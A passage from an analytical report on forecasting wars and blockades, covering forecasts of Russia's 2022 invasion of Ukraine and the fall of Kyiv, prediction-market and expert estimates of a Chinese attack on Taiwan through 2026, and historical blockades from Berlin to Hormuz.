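Memories of Iraq made the American claims harder to trust, as Blinken acknowledged at the UN on 17 February when he mentioned earlier intelligence that had not been borne out. France and Germany had opposed the 2003 invasion. Britain had also been wrong about Iraq's weapons but still agreed with the Americans, probably because it had good intelligence of its own this time. According to LRT's *‘Only Brits and Balts were onboard’* (2022), only Britain and the Baltic states heeded the warnings, though Jones adds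 Canada. The Baltic states had presumably seen less of the secret evidence than Britain had, but their history with Moscow made them think an invasion more likely from the start.

Distrust of the Americans could justify a lower estimate of the chance of invasion, but not dismissing their warning. Suppose a French official thought an invasion was 10% likely on French evidence alone, and 90% likely if the American account was accurate. Even if the official thought that account had only a 20% chance of being accurate, the estimate should have been 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. Yet Jones, citing a *Guardian* investigation published in February 2026, reports that some of NATO's intelligence chiefs "dismissed the idea of an invasion out of hand".

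After about a month of briefings, the allies agreed to start planning for an invasion even though they still disagreed about whether it would happen. Planning required few resources, so it made sense even to governments that thought an invasion unlikely.

Zelensky had much more to lose by acting on the warnings. He feared that mobilising would frighten investors, drive people out of the country and give Putin an excuse to attack. Invasion scares had already cost the economy an estimated $15 billion. His public calm therefore doesn't show what he believed. One adviser, Oleksiy Arestovych, later claimed that the leadership had known the date of the invasion and hidden it to prevent panic. Gustafson and colleagues cite an intelligence adviser close to Zelensky who thought until the last moment that Putin was bluffing. This second account fits better with how the army was positioned. Ukrainian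 commanders had prepared mainly for an attack in the Donbas, and Russian troops north of Kyiv outnumbered Ukrainian troops by 12 to 1 in the opening stages.

Ukraine's military intelligence had agreed with the Americans since November, and the army's commander, General Valery Zaluzhny, wanted to mobilise faster. Some of the government's experts had given a good warning, as had happened in Israel in 1973 and Washington in 1990.

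### The argument that an invasion would be a mistake

General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said after the invasion that his services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. European officials had told reporters much the same before the war. The argument was that Putin would not order an invasion because it would do Russia far more harm than good.

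The French were right about the first step of their argument, that an invasion would bring Russia heavy losses. By August 2023 American officials privately put Russian casualties at 300,000, including 120,000 dead. French and German officials also correctly predicted in November 2021 that Russia would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the forces it had.

The French inference that high costs would deter Putin holds only if he expected the same costs. Gustafson and colleagues call the French error mirror imaging, the assumption that an opponent reasons as you would. Putin seems to have expected a short, easy war. He had written in July 2021 that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. Before the invasion, Russian intelligence studied political attitudes in Ukraine and found discontent, which he apparently took as a sign that few would fight for the government. The invading army had supplies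 for about four days, and some soldiers packed dress uniforms for a victory parade.

The argument also leaves out what Putin might lose by waiting. Burns thought Putin saw his opportunity to control Ukraine closing, and Hanania was persuaded partly by an essay arguing that Ukraine would be better able to defend itself later. Knowing that a leader is rational doesn't help much unless forecasters also know what he believes. Hanania assumed that Putin was rational, as the French did, but concluded that Putin would invade, because he thought Ukraine was weak.

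A forecaster can still use the argument that an invasion would be a mistake, but should lower the estimate much less than the French did. As an illustration, suppose half of all invasions look like mistakes to outsiders beforehand, as the Argentine and Iraqi ones did, and that an invasion would have looked like a mistake in 80% of the crises that pass without one. Seeing that an invasion looks like a mistake then multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.8, which lowers a 50% chance to 38%. Nobody has counted the real shares, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

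Russia's preparations were evidence that it would invade. By the end of January, the Americans had revealed that Russia was building field hospitals and moving blood supplies towards the border. Like the Iraqi supply columns of July 1990, these were hard to explain as part of a bluff. The French could have known about the hospitals without access to Putin's plans.

The Americans also did not have to guess what Putin thought an invasion would cost, because the plans they had obtained assumed a quick victory. By October 2021, according to Gustafson and colleagues, they knew that the Russians expected to take Kyiv in 72 hours. Someone who had seen that plan could agree with Burkhard's argument about costs and still expect an invasion.

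In March 2022 France reportedly removed its military intelligence chief, General Eric Vidaud, for not briefing adequately on the Russian threat. His service had been wrong about whether Russia would attack, but it had judged more accurately than the Americans how difficult the war would be.

### The expected fall of Kyiv

Officials and experts also forecast how the war would go, often with more confidence. American analysts thought Kyiv could easily fall. Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, recalled being told that Russia would conquer the country in four to five days. In November 2021, scholars at CSIS wrote that Russian forces would probably overrun Kyiv "in a matter of hours" if they invaded, and in January The Economist compared the likely advance to the American drive on Baghdad in 2003. The Bulwark's *How Did the Experts Get Ukraine So Wrong?* collects these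 and other examples.

Crowds of forecasters were just as confident at first. Metaculus asked whether Kyiv would fall by 1 April, and the city counted as fallen only if Russia took six of its ten districts. The table combines figures from several posts on Astral Codex Ten, including *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022).

| Date in 2022 | Kyiv falls by 1 April | At least three of six big cities fall by 1 June |
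|---|---|---|
| 24 February, highest point | 90% | |
| 28 February | 69% | 71% |
| 14 March | 14% | 70% |
| 21 March | 2% | 53% |

The 90% forecast has a Brier score of 0.81, far worse than any of the same site's forecasts of the invasion itself. Forecasters corrected it quickly as reports came in that Russian paratroopers had been driven back and that Zelensky was refusing to leave. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket at one point gave Zelensky only a 12% chance of still being president on 22 April. By 14 March, forecasters put that chance at 80%. They were slower to revise their forecasts for the other cities, and by June Russia had taken only two of the six, Kherson and Mariupol.

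The crowd was right within three weeks, which is impressive, but governments were deciding in the first days whether to send weapons and whether to help Zelensky escape. During those days, the crowd's forecasts were no better than the intelligence agencies'.

A forecast of 90% was too high, but Kyiv was in danger. On 12 January Burns had told Zelensky that Russia meant to seize Hostomel, an airport north-west of the city, and fly in troops. The Russians did land there, and Ukraine had few troops in the north. The Russians failed partly because they kept reinforcing the landing without having destroyed Ukraine's air defences. With better planning they might have succeeded, so a forecast of 50% would probably have been about right.

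### Why those who foresaw the invasion misjudged the war

Astral Codex Ten graded several commentators a few days into the war and found that those who thought Ukraine was weak tended to predict the invasion correctly but wrongly expected Kyiv to fall. If Russia could win in a week, invading looked attractive, and Putin apparently thought so too. Commentators who saw how hard the war would be tended to assume that Putin also saw this and therefore wouldn't invade.

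| Commentator | On the invasion | On the war |
|---|---|---|
| Edward Luttwak, military strategist | Wrong: "Putin is not a fool" | Right: Russia had too few troops |
| Anatoly Karlin, Russian nationalist writer | Right | Wrong: resistance would collapse within a week |
| Richard Hanania | Right: 65% on 2 February, 95% on the 21st | Wrong: quick collapse, no insurgency |

The blogger thought that Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity executive, might have been right about both the invasion and Ukraine's resistance, but Alperovitch had written little about the resistance. Three people are too few to generalize from, and the blogger chose them because they had taken strong positions. However, the intelligence agencies fit the same pattern. The Americans foresaw the invasion and expected Kyiv to fall, while the French did not expect an invasion because they thought it would go badly for Russia.

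Having Russia's plan may have made the American error worse. The plan was excellent evidence of Putin's intentions, but its timetable was only his forecast, based on poor information about Ukraine. Gustafson and colleagues infer from documents leaked in 2023 that American analysts also knew much less about Ukraine's army than about Russia's.

Another reason was the collapse of Afghanistan's government in August 2021, which came as American troops left and sooner than American officials expected. Hanania had predicted that the Taliban would probably take Kabul that year, and he admitted that he had probably drawn too strong a lesson from being right. Gustafson and colleagues suspect that intelligence analysts overcorrected in the same way, but they have no document comparable to the Butler review, which made such a finding about Iraq.

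There was evidence that Ukrainians would fight. Their army had been holding a front line in the Donbas for eight years. *Poll* (Slipchenko, 2021) describes a December 2021 survey in which more than half said they would resist an invasion, and 33.3% said they would use weapons. People often promise more than they do, but a third of Ukraine's adults was about 10 million people. If only one in twenty of them had meant it, half a million would have fought.

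### Later reviews of the error

The harshest review was *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a CSIS report that O'Brien and Eliot Cohen, another military scholar, published in September 2024. They argue that experts grossly overestimated the Russian army and dismissed Ukraine's chances, and that the experts' certainty was as remarkable as their error. CSIS was reviewing its own scholars among others, since it had published the forecast that Kyiv would fall in hours.

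The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) argues that how wars start, unfold and end is inherently hard to predict. That is true, and it excuses a forecaster who gave a 60% chance to an outcome that didn't happen, but not one who said that Kyiv would fall in hours. If wars are hard to predict, forecasters shouldn't be nearly certain about their results.

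Gustafson and colleagues are more forgiving of the analysts. They write that analysts can count tanks and aircraft, but only fighting tests training, morale and command. They also write that the West had long overstated what Russia's military reforms after 2008 had achieved. Russia's easy success in Crimea was poor evidence of how its army would perform against an enemy that fought back.

Jones's 2026 account suggests that the popular explanation, that the Americans underrated Ukrainian courage, is only partly right. General Scott Berrier, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted he had doubted Ukraine's will to fight, which he called "a bad assessment". But Burns said American analysts had no doubt the Ukrainians were determined to defend their country. Milley and his colleagues agreed, but still expected Kyiv to fall because Russia had far more troops and weapons. Their main error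 was overestimating how well the Russian army could use its numbers.

O'Brien and Cohen think pessimism about Ukraine's chances did harm. They write that experts had argued for years against arming Ukraine on the grounds that any war would be over before the weapons could matter, and that some governments hesitated for the same reason after the war began. A government that puts Kyiv's chance of holding out at 40% rather than 5% has much more reason to send weapons that take months to learn. By contrast, Gustafson and colleagues credit the forecast of the invasion with strengthening the case in London for sending light anti-tank missiles. Britain began flying them to Ukraine in January, five weeks before the invasion.

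## Forecasts of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, 2021–2026

On 9 March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told a Senate committee that the threat to Taiwan would become manifest "in the next six years". The period up to March 2027 became known as the "Davidson window", according to Fox News. Davidson gave no probability and didn't claim that China had chosen a date. He was also asking the senators for more money for his command.

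### How 2027 became a forecast

In June 2021 General Mark Milley told Congress that China's leader, Xi Jinping, wanted the armed forces to be able to seize Taiwan by 2027, their centenary. Milley called this a goal for capability, not a sign of intent, and thought an attack in the near future was unlikely. In February 2023 William Burns, the CIA's director, said Xi had ordered the military to be ready by 2027 to invade successfully, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in 2027 or any other year. *U.S. Intelligence* (Liang 2026) points out that many people still interpreted the order as a plan to invade.

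China has never publicly confirmed the order. According to an American official, Xi told President Biden in November 2023 that he had heard about supposed Chinese plans to attack in 2027 or 2035 and that there were none. His denial is weak evidence, because a leader planning an attack would have said the same.

If the order to be ready by 2027 is real, it should affect forecasts for the years after 2027 more than for the years before. An army that isn't ready to cross the strait is unlikely to try, and one that becomes ready in 2027 could attack in 2028, 2035 or not at all. Treating 2027 as a deadline for invasion puts most of the risk in the years when the army is least prepared.

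Some officers named earlier dates. In October 2022 Admiral Michael Gilday, the head of the US Navy, said he thought the 2027 window had to be a 2022 or potentially a 2023 window. In January 2023 the press obtained a memo by General Mike Minihan, who ran the US Air Force's transport command. "My gut tells me we will fight in 2025," he wrote. He reasoned that Xi had secured a third term, that Taiwan's 2024 election would give him a pretext, and that the American election that year would distract Washington. The Pentagon said the memo did not represent its view.

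Officials kept citing 2027 after these corrections, partly because the date helps them urge action and plan. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, cited Xi's order when he called 2026 "an urgent year to build deterrence", as the Taipei Times (2025) reported. General Ronald Clark, the US Army's commander in the Pacific, said in October 2026 that the window still mattered as a date for American forces to be ready, according to Radio Free Asia's *美太平洋陆军司令：“戴维森窗口”仍有意义 2027年是美军战备节点* (2026). Preparing for what an opponent will be able to do is sensible even if an attack is unlikely, but outsiders can easily mistake a military planning date for a prediction.

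### What specialists expected

Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues (2022), in *TRIP Snap Poll 17 Report*, asked American international relations scholars whether China would use military force against Taiwan or Taiwanese forces within a year. The poll ran from 10 to 14 March 2022, about two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Of 852 scholars, 7% said yes, 71% said no and 22% didn't know. Among the 170 who studied East Asia, 4% said yes.

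CSIS surveyed 64 specialists in August and September 2022, just after China held unprecedented exercises around the island. About 83% thought China had no plan to use significant force by 2027. When asked about the next ten years, 63% called an invasion "possible", 27% unlikely and 8% likely, while 52% thought deliberate force short of invasion, such as a blockade, was likely or very likely. Sherman Kent wanted analysts to say "possible" only when they couldn't estimate the odds, so the most common answer about invasion can't be converted into a probability.

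Lin, Hart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 52 American and 35 Taiwanese experts in late 2023 and asked separately about a quarantine, a blockade and an invasion.

| China could do this effectively now | American experts | Taiwanese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine led by law enforcement | 90% | 62% |
| Military blockade | 80% | 60% |
| Amphibious invasion | 27% | 17% |

The experts thought a quarantine was Beijing's most likely move if it wanted to punish Taiwan without forcing immediate unification. On the assumption that Beijing wanted immediate unification, about 80% thought a blockade with heavy use of force was likely within five years. Lin and colleagues did not ask how likely Beijing was to want that, so the 80% figure is not a forecast of a blockade. Only 13% of the Americans and 6% of the Taiwanese thought the 2027 goal would affect Beijing's choice among the three options.

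### Converting the forecasts to yearly rates

Forecasts with different deadlines, such as a 10% chance of an attack by 2028 and a 25% chance by 2030, are easier to compare as yearly rates. If the chance of an attack before the deadline is P and T years remain, the yearly rate is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T), assuming the risk is the same every year. For example, a 10% chance with 2.1 years left gives a yearly rate of 1 − 0.9^(1/2.1), or 4.9%.

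*Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022), a Metaculus question, is the longest public series, with forecasts since May 2022. Each deadline is 1 January of the year named, so "by 2028" excludes 2028. A separate Metaculus question covers a full-scale blockade.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gives a crowd's estimate that China would invade, blockade or attack the main island within six months. On Polymarket, the contract for an invasion by the end of 2026 stood at 7.5% in late April, according to The Sharp Take's *Will China Invade Taiwan?* (2026). Its rules, copied in Struct's *Will China invade Taiwan by end of 2026?*, cover an offensive to take any inhabited island that Taiwan governs. Seizing Kinmen, a few kilometres from the Chinese coast, would therefore count. Traders also bet play money on Manifold's *Will China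 launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*

| Forecast | Event | Chance | Years left | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, December 2024 | Full-scale invasion | 25% by 2030 | 5.0 | 5.6% |
| Metaculus, December 2024 | Full-scale invasion | 35% by 2035 | 10.0 | 4.2% |
| Metaculus, mid-2025 | Full-scale invasion | 20% by 2028 | 2.5 | 8.5% |
| Metaculus, mid-2025 | Full-scale invasion | 30% by 2030 | 4.5 | 7.6% |
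| Metaculus, November 2025 | Full-scale invasion | 10% by 2028 | 2.1 | 4.9% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Full-scale blockade | 40% by 2030 | 4.1 | 11.7% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Full-scale blockade | 70% by 2035 | 9.1 | 12.4% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, November 2025 | Invasion, blockade or attack on the main island | 1% in six months | 0.5 | 2.0% |
| Polymarket, late April 2026 | Invasion, including inhabited outlying islands | 7.5% by the end of 2026 | 0.67 | 11.0% |
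| Manifold, May 2026 | Full-scale invasion | 32% before 2030 | 3.6 | 10.2% |

Estimates of the chance of an invasion range from about 4% to 11% a year. Polymarket's is the highest, partly because its question is the broadest. Metaculus's forecast for 2028 fell from 20% to 10% within a few months in 2025. If the risk had stayed constant, the shorter time remaining would have lowered the forecast only to about 17%.

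Metaculus's blockade forecast and the RAND crowd's are hard to reconcile. RAND's question includes a blockade, yet the RAND crowd's yearly rate is about a sixth of Metaculus's for a blockade alone. Both could be right if the risk was 2% in the first year and then jumped to about 15% a year until 2030. More likely, the two crowds disagree. Only 90 people had answered the blockade question, compared with 886 for the invasion question. None of these crowds gave a separate estimate for a quarantine, which the specialists considered the most likely form of coercion.

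Yearly rates also become unreliable close to a deadline. Polyguana's *Will China invade Taiwan by March 31, 2026?* shows a price of 1% with 15 days left, which converts to 22% a year. Traders almost certainly didn't think the risk was that high. For the 30 June contract in late April, Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by June 30, 2026?* gives a price of 3 cents and Improve the News gives 2%. This one-cent difference changes the yearly rate from roughly 16% to roughly 11%.

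Few of the superforecasters' estimates are available for comparison, because their company sells most of its forecasts to clients.

### The official view in 2026

American intelligence agencies concluded in their joint assessment of March 2026 that Xi and his colleagues did "not currently plan" to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification (Office of the Director of National Intelligence 2026). They also judged that Chinese officials saw a high risk that an invasion would fail, especially if the United States intervened. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had said that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027 (Army Times 2026). The two statements are compatible, because China could prepare to be capable of invading by 2027 without planning to invade that year.

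The Washington Times (2026) complained that the assessment minimised the threat from China. The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese research institute, noted that the assessment's unclassified analysis covers only invasion, so it gives no estimate for a blockade or a quarantine. The word "currently" also limits the assessment, because plans can change. Soviet leaders had agreed not to send troops to Afghanistan nine months before they invaded. An invasion across 130 kilometres of sea would need far more preparation than that one did, but a commission that advises Congress warned in late 2025 that China could now blockade or invade Taiwan "with little advance warning", according to Focus Taiwan's *China could invade Taiwan with 'little advance warning'* (2025).

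On 1 October 2026 Reuters reported that US officials thought an invasion before 2028 "increasingly unlikely" (*US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline*, The Straits Times, 2026). Its anonymous sources were two current officials, one former official and another person familiar with the matter. Their main reasons were that Xi's anti-corruption campaign had delayed the military's preparations and that Beijing wanted to see whether Taiwan's election in January 2028 would produce a friendlier government.

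The officials added that Xi had not withdrawn the 2027 readiness goal. But his purges had left only him and one other active member on the seven-seat commission that runs the armed forces. One official said that Chinese commanders seemed dissatisfied with their readiness, and that they had learned from the wars in Ukraine and Iran that an invasion must be quick.

Specialists disagree about how much the purges matter. Amanda Hsiao of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told CNN (2026) in March that they had "effectively set aside" an invasion for at least two years. *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 79 specialists surveyed in December 2025, before the purges reached their full extent. Only 13% thought the purges would prevent China from using significant force in the next two years, while 57% thought they had done major damage but would not prevent it.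 The two views conflict less than they seem to, because significant force could include a blockade, which the loss of senior generals would probably hamper less than an invasion.

Taiwan's 2028 presidential election is a better reason to expect Beijing to delay an attack than to expect peace. If the ruling Democratic Progressive Party wins a fourth term, and especially if President Lai Ching-te is re-elected, Beijing may become more inclined to use force. "I think 2028 becomes pretty sporty," one official told Reuters. Officials disagreed about whether Beijing would also wait for the American election that November.

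If these officials are right, a constant yearly rate is misleading. If, for example, only 2 of the 32 percentage points in Manifold's forecast applied to the period before 2028, the other 30 would imply a risk of about 17% a year in 2028 and 2029. A reader who saw only the 10% average would prepare too much for 2027 and too little for the next two years.

Senator Tammy Duckworth warned in July 2026 that China was more likely to impose an economic blockade on Taiwan in 2028 than to invade, and that it might present the blockade as a maritime safety measure, according to Focus Taiwan's *Duckworth warns China may opt for economic blockade of Taiwan in 2028* (2026). Her warning is consistent with the officials' forecast, which was about invasion.

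"Increasingly unlikely" also leaves the probability unclear. The American agencies' written standard defines "unlikely" as 20% to 45%. The officials were talking to a reporter and surely meant much less than 45%, but readers can infer from the phrase only that the officials' estimate had fallen.

### Was the alarm after February 2022 an overcorrection?

Gilday and Minihan gave their early dates within a year of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and both were wrong. The shock of that invasion may have made them too quick to expect another large war. Liu (2026) argued in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* that the countdown to 2027 had caused needless panic and distorted priorities.

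Liu's main evidence that Beijing will hold back is a building boom in Fujian, the Chinese province facing Taiwan, which includes an airport three kilometres from Kinmen. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Russia finished an expensive gas pipeline to Germany in September 2021, five months before it invaded Ukraine and lost the chance to use it. Liu also argues that war would do China too much damage, but the French expected Putin not to invade Ukraine for the same reason.

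Most of the evidence on timing counts against overcorrection. Davidson and Milley had pointed to 2027 before Russia invaded Ukraine. The American agencies had predicted that invasion, so they had no miss to make up for. Their big mistake was expecting Kyiv to fall, and correcting it should have made them think Taiwan would be harder to seize. China also gave them new grounds for concern in August 2022, when it fired missiles over the island after a visit by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House.

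The scholars polled in March 2022 showed no general panic either. Asked whether an attack on Taiwan had become more or less likely than a month earlier, before Russia invaded Ukraine, 34% said less likely and 20% said more likely. In the CSIS survey, 80% thought that even the August exercises did not mean China was speeding up its timetable. Most specialists' views therefore don't fit overcorrection, though it may explain what a few officers said. Metaculus's series can't settle the matter because it began in May 2022, after the invasion.

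Another possibility is that the warnings deterred an attack. They helped justify arms for Taiwan and American preparations in the Pacific, and the agencies list US intervention among the factors Beijing considers. The Economist Intelligence Unit, quoted by Improve the News, called the likelihood of that intervention the biggest deterrent to an invasion.

Deterrence could well have kept the risk low throughout, but it poorly explains why officials lowered their estimate in 2026. Neither the purges nor Taiwan's election calendar resulted from American warnings. American support also looked weaker that year, because President Trump was holding up a $14 billion arms package and calling it a "negotiating chip". In the December 2025 survey, 68% of specialists thought China saw the United States as less committed to Taiwan than a year before. If fear of the United States alone had been holding China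 back, estimates of the risk should have risen.

Chinese records would be the best way to tell whether the warnings deterred an attack or were overcorrections. If they deterred one, the records should include a plan that leaders postponed or dropped because of American or Taiwanese preparations. If they were overcorrections, no such plan should exist, and American files should show that analysts raised their estimates after February 2022 without new evidence about China. It is also possible that Xi wanted the option of attacking in 2027 but lost it because of the purges, in which case the early warnings were reasonable and neither explanation is needed.

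Those records may stay closed for decades. Until then, forecasters could give separate probabilities for an attack with and without the delayed arms package, and analysts could record the evidence behind each change in their estimates. Satellite images might also show whether China assembled landing ships and supplies and then dispersed them, although a rehearsal could look the same.

### Which forecasts can be scored

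Several forecasts have passed their deadlines. The Metaculus community gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2025 about a 6% chance on average, and none occurred. This average follows from the community's baseline score of 90.6, as reported by Metaculus. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the right answer, so a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0 and one who is certain of the right answer scores 100.

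| Forecast | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars, March 2022: force within a year | No | 71% right, 7% wrong, the rest unsure |
| Minihan: war in 2025 | No | Wrong, but he gave no probability |
| Metaculus: invasion before 2025, about 6% on average | No | Brier score about 0.004 |
| Metaculus, mid-2025: invasion before 2026, 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| RAND crowd, November 2025: any of three attacks within six months, 1% | No | 0.0001 |
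| Polymarket, late April 2026: invasion by 30 June, 3% | No | 0.0009 |

The forecasts' scores are excellent, but a forecast of 0% every time would have scored even better. China practised blockading Taiwan's ports in late December 2025, during the period RAND's question covered, but the exercise ended within days without becoming a blockade.

Of the forecasts in this section, only the specialists' forecast of a crisis in 2024 was about something that probably happened. In Lin and colagues' survey in late 2023, 67% of the American specialists and 57% of the Taiwanese thought a crisis likely. The survey defined a crisis as a sharp rise in tension with at least one major coercive exercise and renewed threats of force. China began a major exercise on 23 May 2024, three days after Lai took office, and held another in October. About 60% of the Americans had also correctly expected large exercises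 to be Beijing's strongest response to an unwelcome election result, while nearly half of the Taiwanese had expected Beijing to go no further than non-military pressure. Some people would still hesitate to call 2024 comparable to the strait crisis of 1995–96, which the definition used as its model.

Polymarket's contract for 2026 runs until 31 December, and Davidson's six-year period ends in March 2027. Soon afterwards, it will be possible to test the judgement of 83% of CSIS's specialists that China had no plan to use significant force by 2027, and the officials' forecast of no invasion before 2028. The Metaculus forecasts for a blockade and an invasion by 2030 have more than three years left.

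The absence of an attack so far has done little to settle the disagreement over the yearly risk of one. The chance of no attack in the 5.75 years from March 2021 to early December 2026 would have been 55% if the risk were 10% a year and 89% if it were 2%, so the absence of an attack favours the lower estimate by only about 1.6 to 1.

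## Blockades from Berlin in 1948 to the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Many specialists think China is more likely to cut Taiwan off than to invade it, so the record of predicting blockades matters. There are few cases, and no yearly base rate. Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 is the best documented case. Such a closure had been an assumption in Pentagon war games for years, but the officials who planned the attack on Iran discounted it.

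### Why blockades are hard to see coming

A blockade usually needs less visible preparation than an invasion across a border. A country that wants to close a strait may already have the missiles and boats it needs along its coast. A navy already at sea for another reason can start turning ships back within a day of getting the order, as the Americans did off Iran in April 2026. A lack of visible preparations is therefore only weak evidence that a blockade won't happen, just as it was weak evidence that Russia wouldn't invade Crimea.

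A government can also impose a blockade gradually, inspecting a few ships, then delaying many, then stopping most, and it can deny the blockade by blaming repairs or safety rules at every stage. Forecasters have to decide how much traffic must stop before they call it a blockade. Polymarket's contract on Hormuz paid out if Iran "halts or severely restricts" traffic, according to Accrue's *Will Iran close the Strait of Hormuz by...?*

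Much of a blockade's effect comes from insurers and shipowners, whom the blockading government doesn't command. By 4 March 2026 Iran had damaged at least eight ships in the region, and most others stayed away from the strait, which about 70 ships a day used to pass through. *Agentic AI Orchestration of Heterogeneous Economic Models* (2026), a study of the closure's economic effects, puts war-risk insurance in the first days at about $250,000 per supertanker voyage, roughly double the earlier price. An insurer who charged that for a $100 million ship would break even if one ship in 400 were lost. A supertanker carries about 2 million barrels, so the premium came to only about 12 cents a barrel.

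A cost of 12 cents a barrel would have deterred few owners. But insurers withdrew some essential cover from 5 March, crews had the right to refuse to sail, and owners had seen other tankers burn. To predict whether a blockade will work, a forecaster has to predict how hundreds of owners will react to a few attacks.

### Berlin, 1948

After the Second World War, American, British and French troops held the western part of Berlin, deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1947 the CIA warned President Truman that the Soviets might try to force these troops out. On 5 March 1948 General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, cabled Washington that war might now come "with dramatic suddenness". The intelligence agencies answered within two weeks that war was not probable in the next 60 days.

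They were right about war, but the Soviet Union was choosing a measure short of it. In early April it demanded to inspect Western military trains, and Clay had to fly in supplies for several days. On 24 June, just after the Western powers had introduced a new currency, Soviet officials cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors and blamed technical difficulties. This was a blockade as this report defines it, except that West Berlin was not a state. Anyone who had treated the April demand as a sign of a coming blockade would have had almost three months' warning.

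Forecasts of the blockade's effect were worse. The Americans first thought they could fly in 500 to 700 tons a day, but the city needed about 4,500. By April 1949 aircraft were bringing nearly 8,000 tons a day, and the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May. Stalin presumably also expected an airlift to fail, since he had little reason to impose a blockade that aircraft could defeat.

### The Straits of Tiran, 1967

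Israeli ships reach the Red Sea from the port of Eilat through the Straits of Tiran, which Egypt can close from the Sinai shore. Israel announced in 1957 that it would treat a closure as an attack. UN troops then took up positions overlooking the straits.

Israeli military intelligence did not expect a war with Egypt before about 1970, because much of the Egyptian army was fighting in Yemen. In mid-May 1967 the Soviet Union falsely told Egypt that Israel was massing troops against Syria. President Gamal Abdel Nasser sent his army into Sinai, and on 16 May he asked the UN troops to leave. On 22 May he announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping.

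A forecaster had six days between those two steps to predict the closure. It was an obvious possibility once the UN troops were leaving, but Israel's threat of war was a good reason to think that Nasser would not order it. He did, and Israel attacked on 5 June.

American analysts predicted the course of the 1967 war much better than they had predicted Egypt's closure of the Strait of Tiran. On 25 May, Israel gave Washington an alarming estimate of Arab strength. Within hours, the CIA concluded that the estimate was probably meant to win American support and weapons. Its analysts thought Israel could gain control of the air over Sinai within 24 hours if it struck first, or in two or three days if Egypt did. They expected Israel to win within one to two weeks. Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the first morning, and the war lasted six days.

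That estimate was accurate partly because the analysts were judging things they could count and had watched for years, such as aircraft, pilots and maintenance. It also shaped policy, since President Johnson could tell the Israelis they would win without American help. But it didn't help anyone foresee what would start the war.

### Qatar in 2017 and the Black Sea in 2022

On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt broke off relations with Qatar and closed their ports and airspace to it. Saudi Arabia also closed Qatar's only land border, across which Qatar had imported about 40% of its food. Few people outside the four governments seem to have expected this, although three of them had withdrawn their ambassadors in a similar quarrel in 2014. The 2017 quarrel had become public less than two weeks before the closures, when hackers posted fake remarks by Qatar's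 ruler on the state news agency's website.

Qatar called the measures a blockade, and its neighbours called them a boycott. The neighbours' term fits the definition used here better, because their navies did not stop other countries' ships from sailing to Doha. Shipping companies soon rerouted cargo through Oman, and Turkey and Iran sent food. Qatar held out for three and a half years, until its neighbours gave up in January 2021. People could have disagreed throughout about whether a forecast of a "blockade of Qatar" had come true.

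Russia's blockade of Ukraine's Black Sea ports was easier to foresee, because it came with the invasion of February 2022. In mid-February Russia closed large areas of the sea for naval exercises. On 15 February, nine days before the invasion, the committee that advises London's marine insurers added Russian and Ukrainian waters in the Black Sea to its list of dangerous areas. Even a small chance of losing a ship justifies a higher premium, so the insurers did not need to think war was likely.

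Russia's blockade of Ukraine held up about 20 million tonnes of grain and caused fears of a long food crisis. Russia allowed some exports under a deal that began in July 2022, then left the deal a year later. By then Ukrainian missiles and drones had pushed the Russian fleet back, and Ukraine opened its own route along the coast. By early 2024 it was exporting by sea at close to its prewar rate. In Berlin, Qatar and Ukraine, the people under blockade found ways around it that few had expected at the start, although three cases are too few to generalize from.

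### Threats to close Hormuz, 2011–2025

The Strait of Hormuz lies between Iran and Oman, and before 2026 about a fifth of the world's oil passed through it. In late 2011, as Western governments prepared new sanctions, Iranian officials threatened to stop that traffic. *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump*, a New York Times article in the Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that President Obama sent Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, a secret message warning that interference with the strait would bring a severe military response. Iran backed down, so forecasters who had given a probability near zero scored well on the tournament question about whether Iran would blockade the strait before 2014.

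Dennis Ross, a senior official in Obama's White House, concluded that Iran would not risk its leaders' survival by closing the Strait of Hormuz. His reasoning implied that Iran might well close it if their survival was already at risk.

In June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran's parliament voted in favour of closing the strait, but the country's leaders did not close it. Some officials later took this as evidence that Iran was bluffing, but it was weak evidence, because a ceasefire began two days after the strikes and nobody had tried to overthrow the government. Someone who thought Iran would never close the strait and someone who thought it would do so only to survive would both have expected it to stay open.

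### Planning for a closed strait

Energy planners had twice left a full closure of the strait out of their exercises. Axios' *A closed Strait of Hormuz was once unthinkable* describes a 2007 exercise by SAFE, an American energy security nonprofit. "The idea was laughed out of the room," recalled Sam Ori, who worked on it. The group chose a smaller disruption, which in the exercise pushed oil to $165 a barrel within a year.

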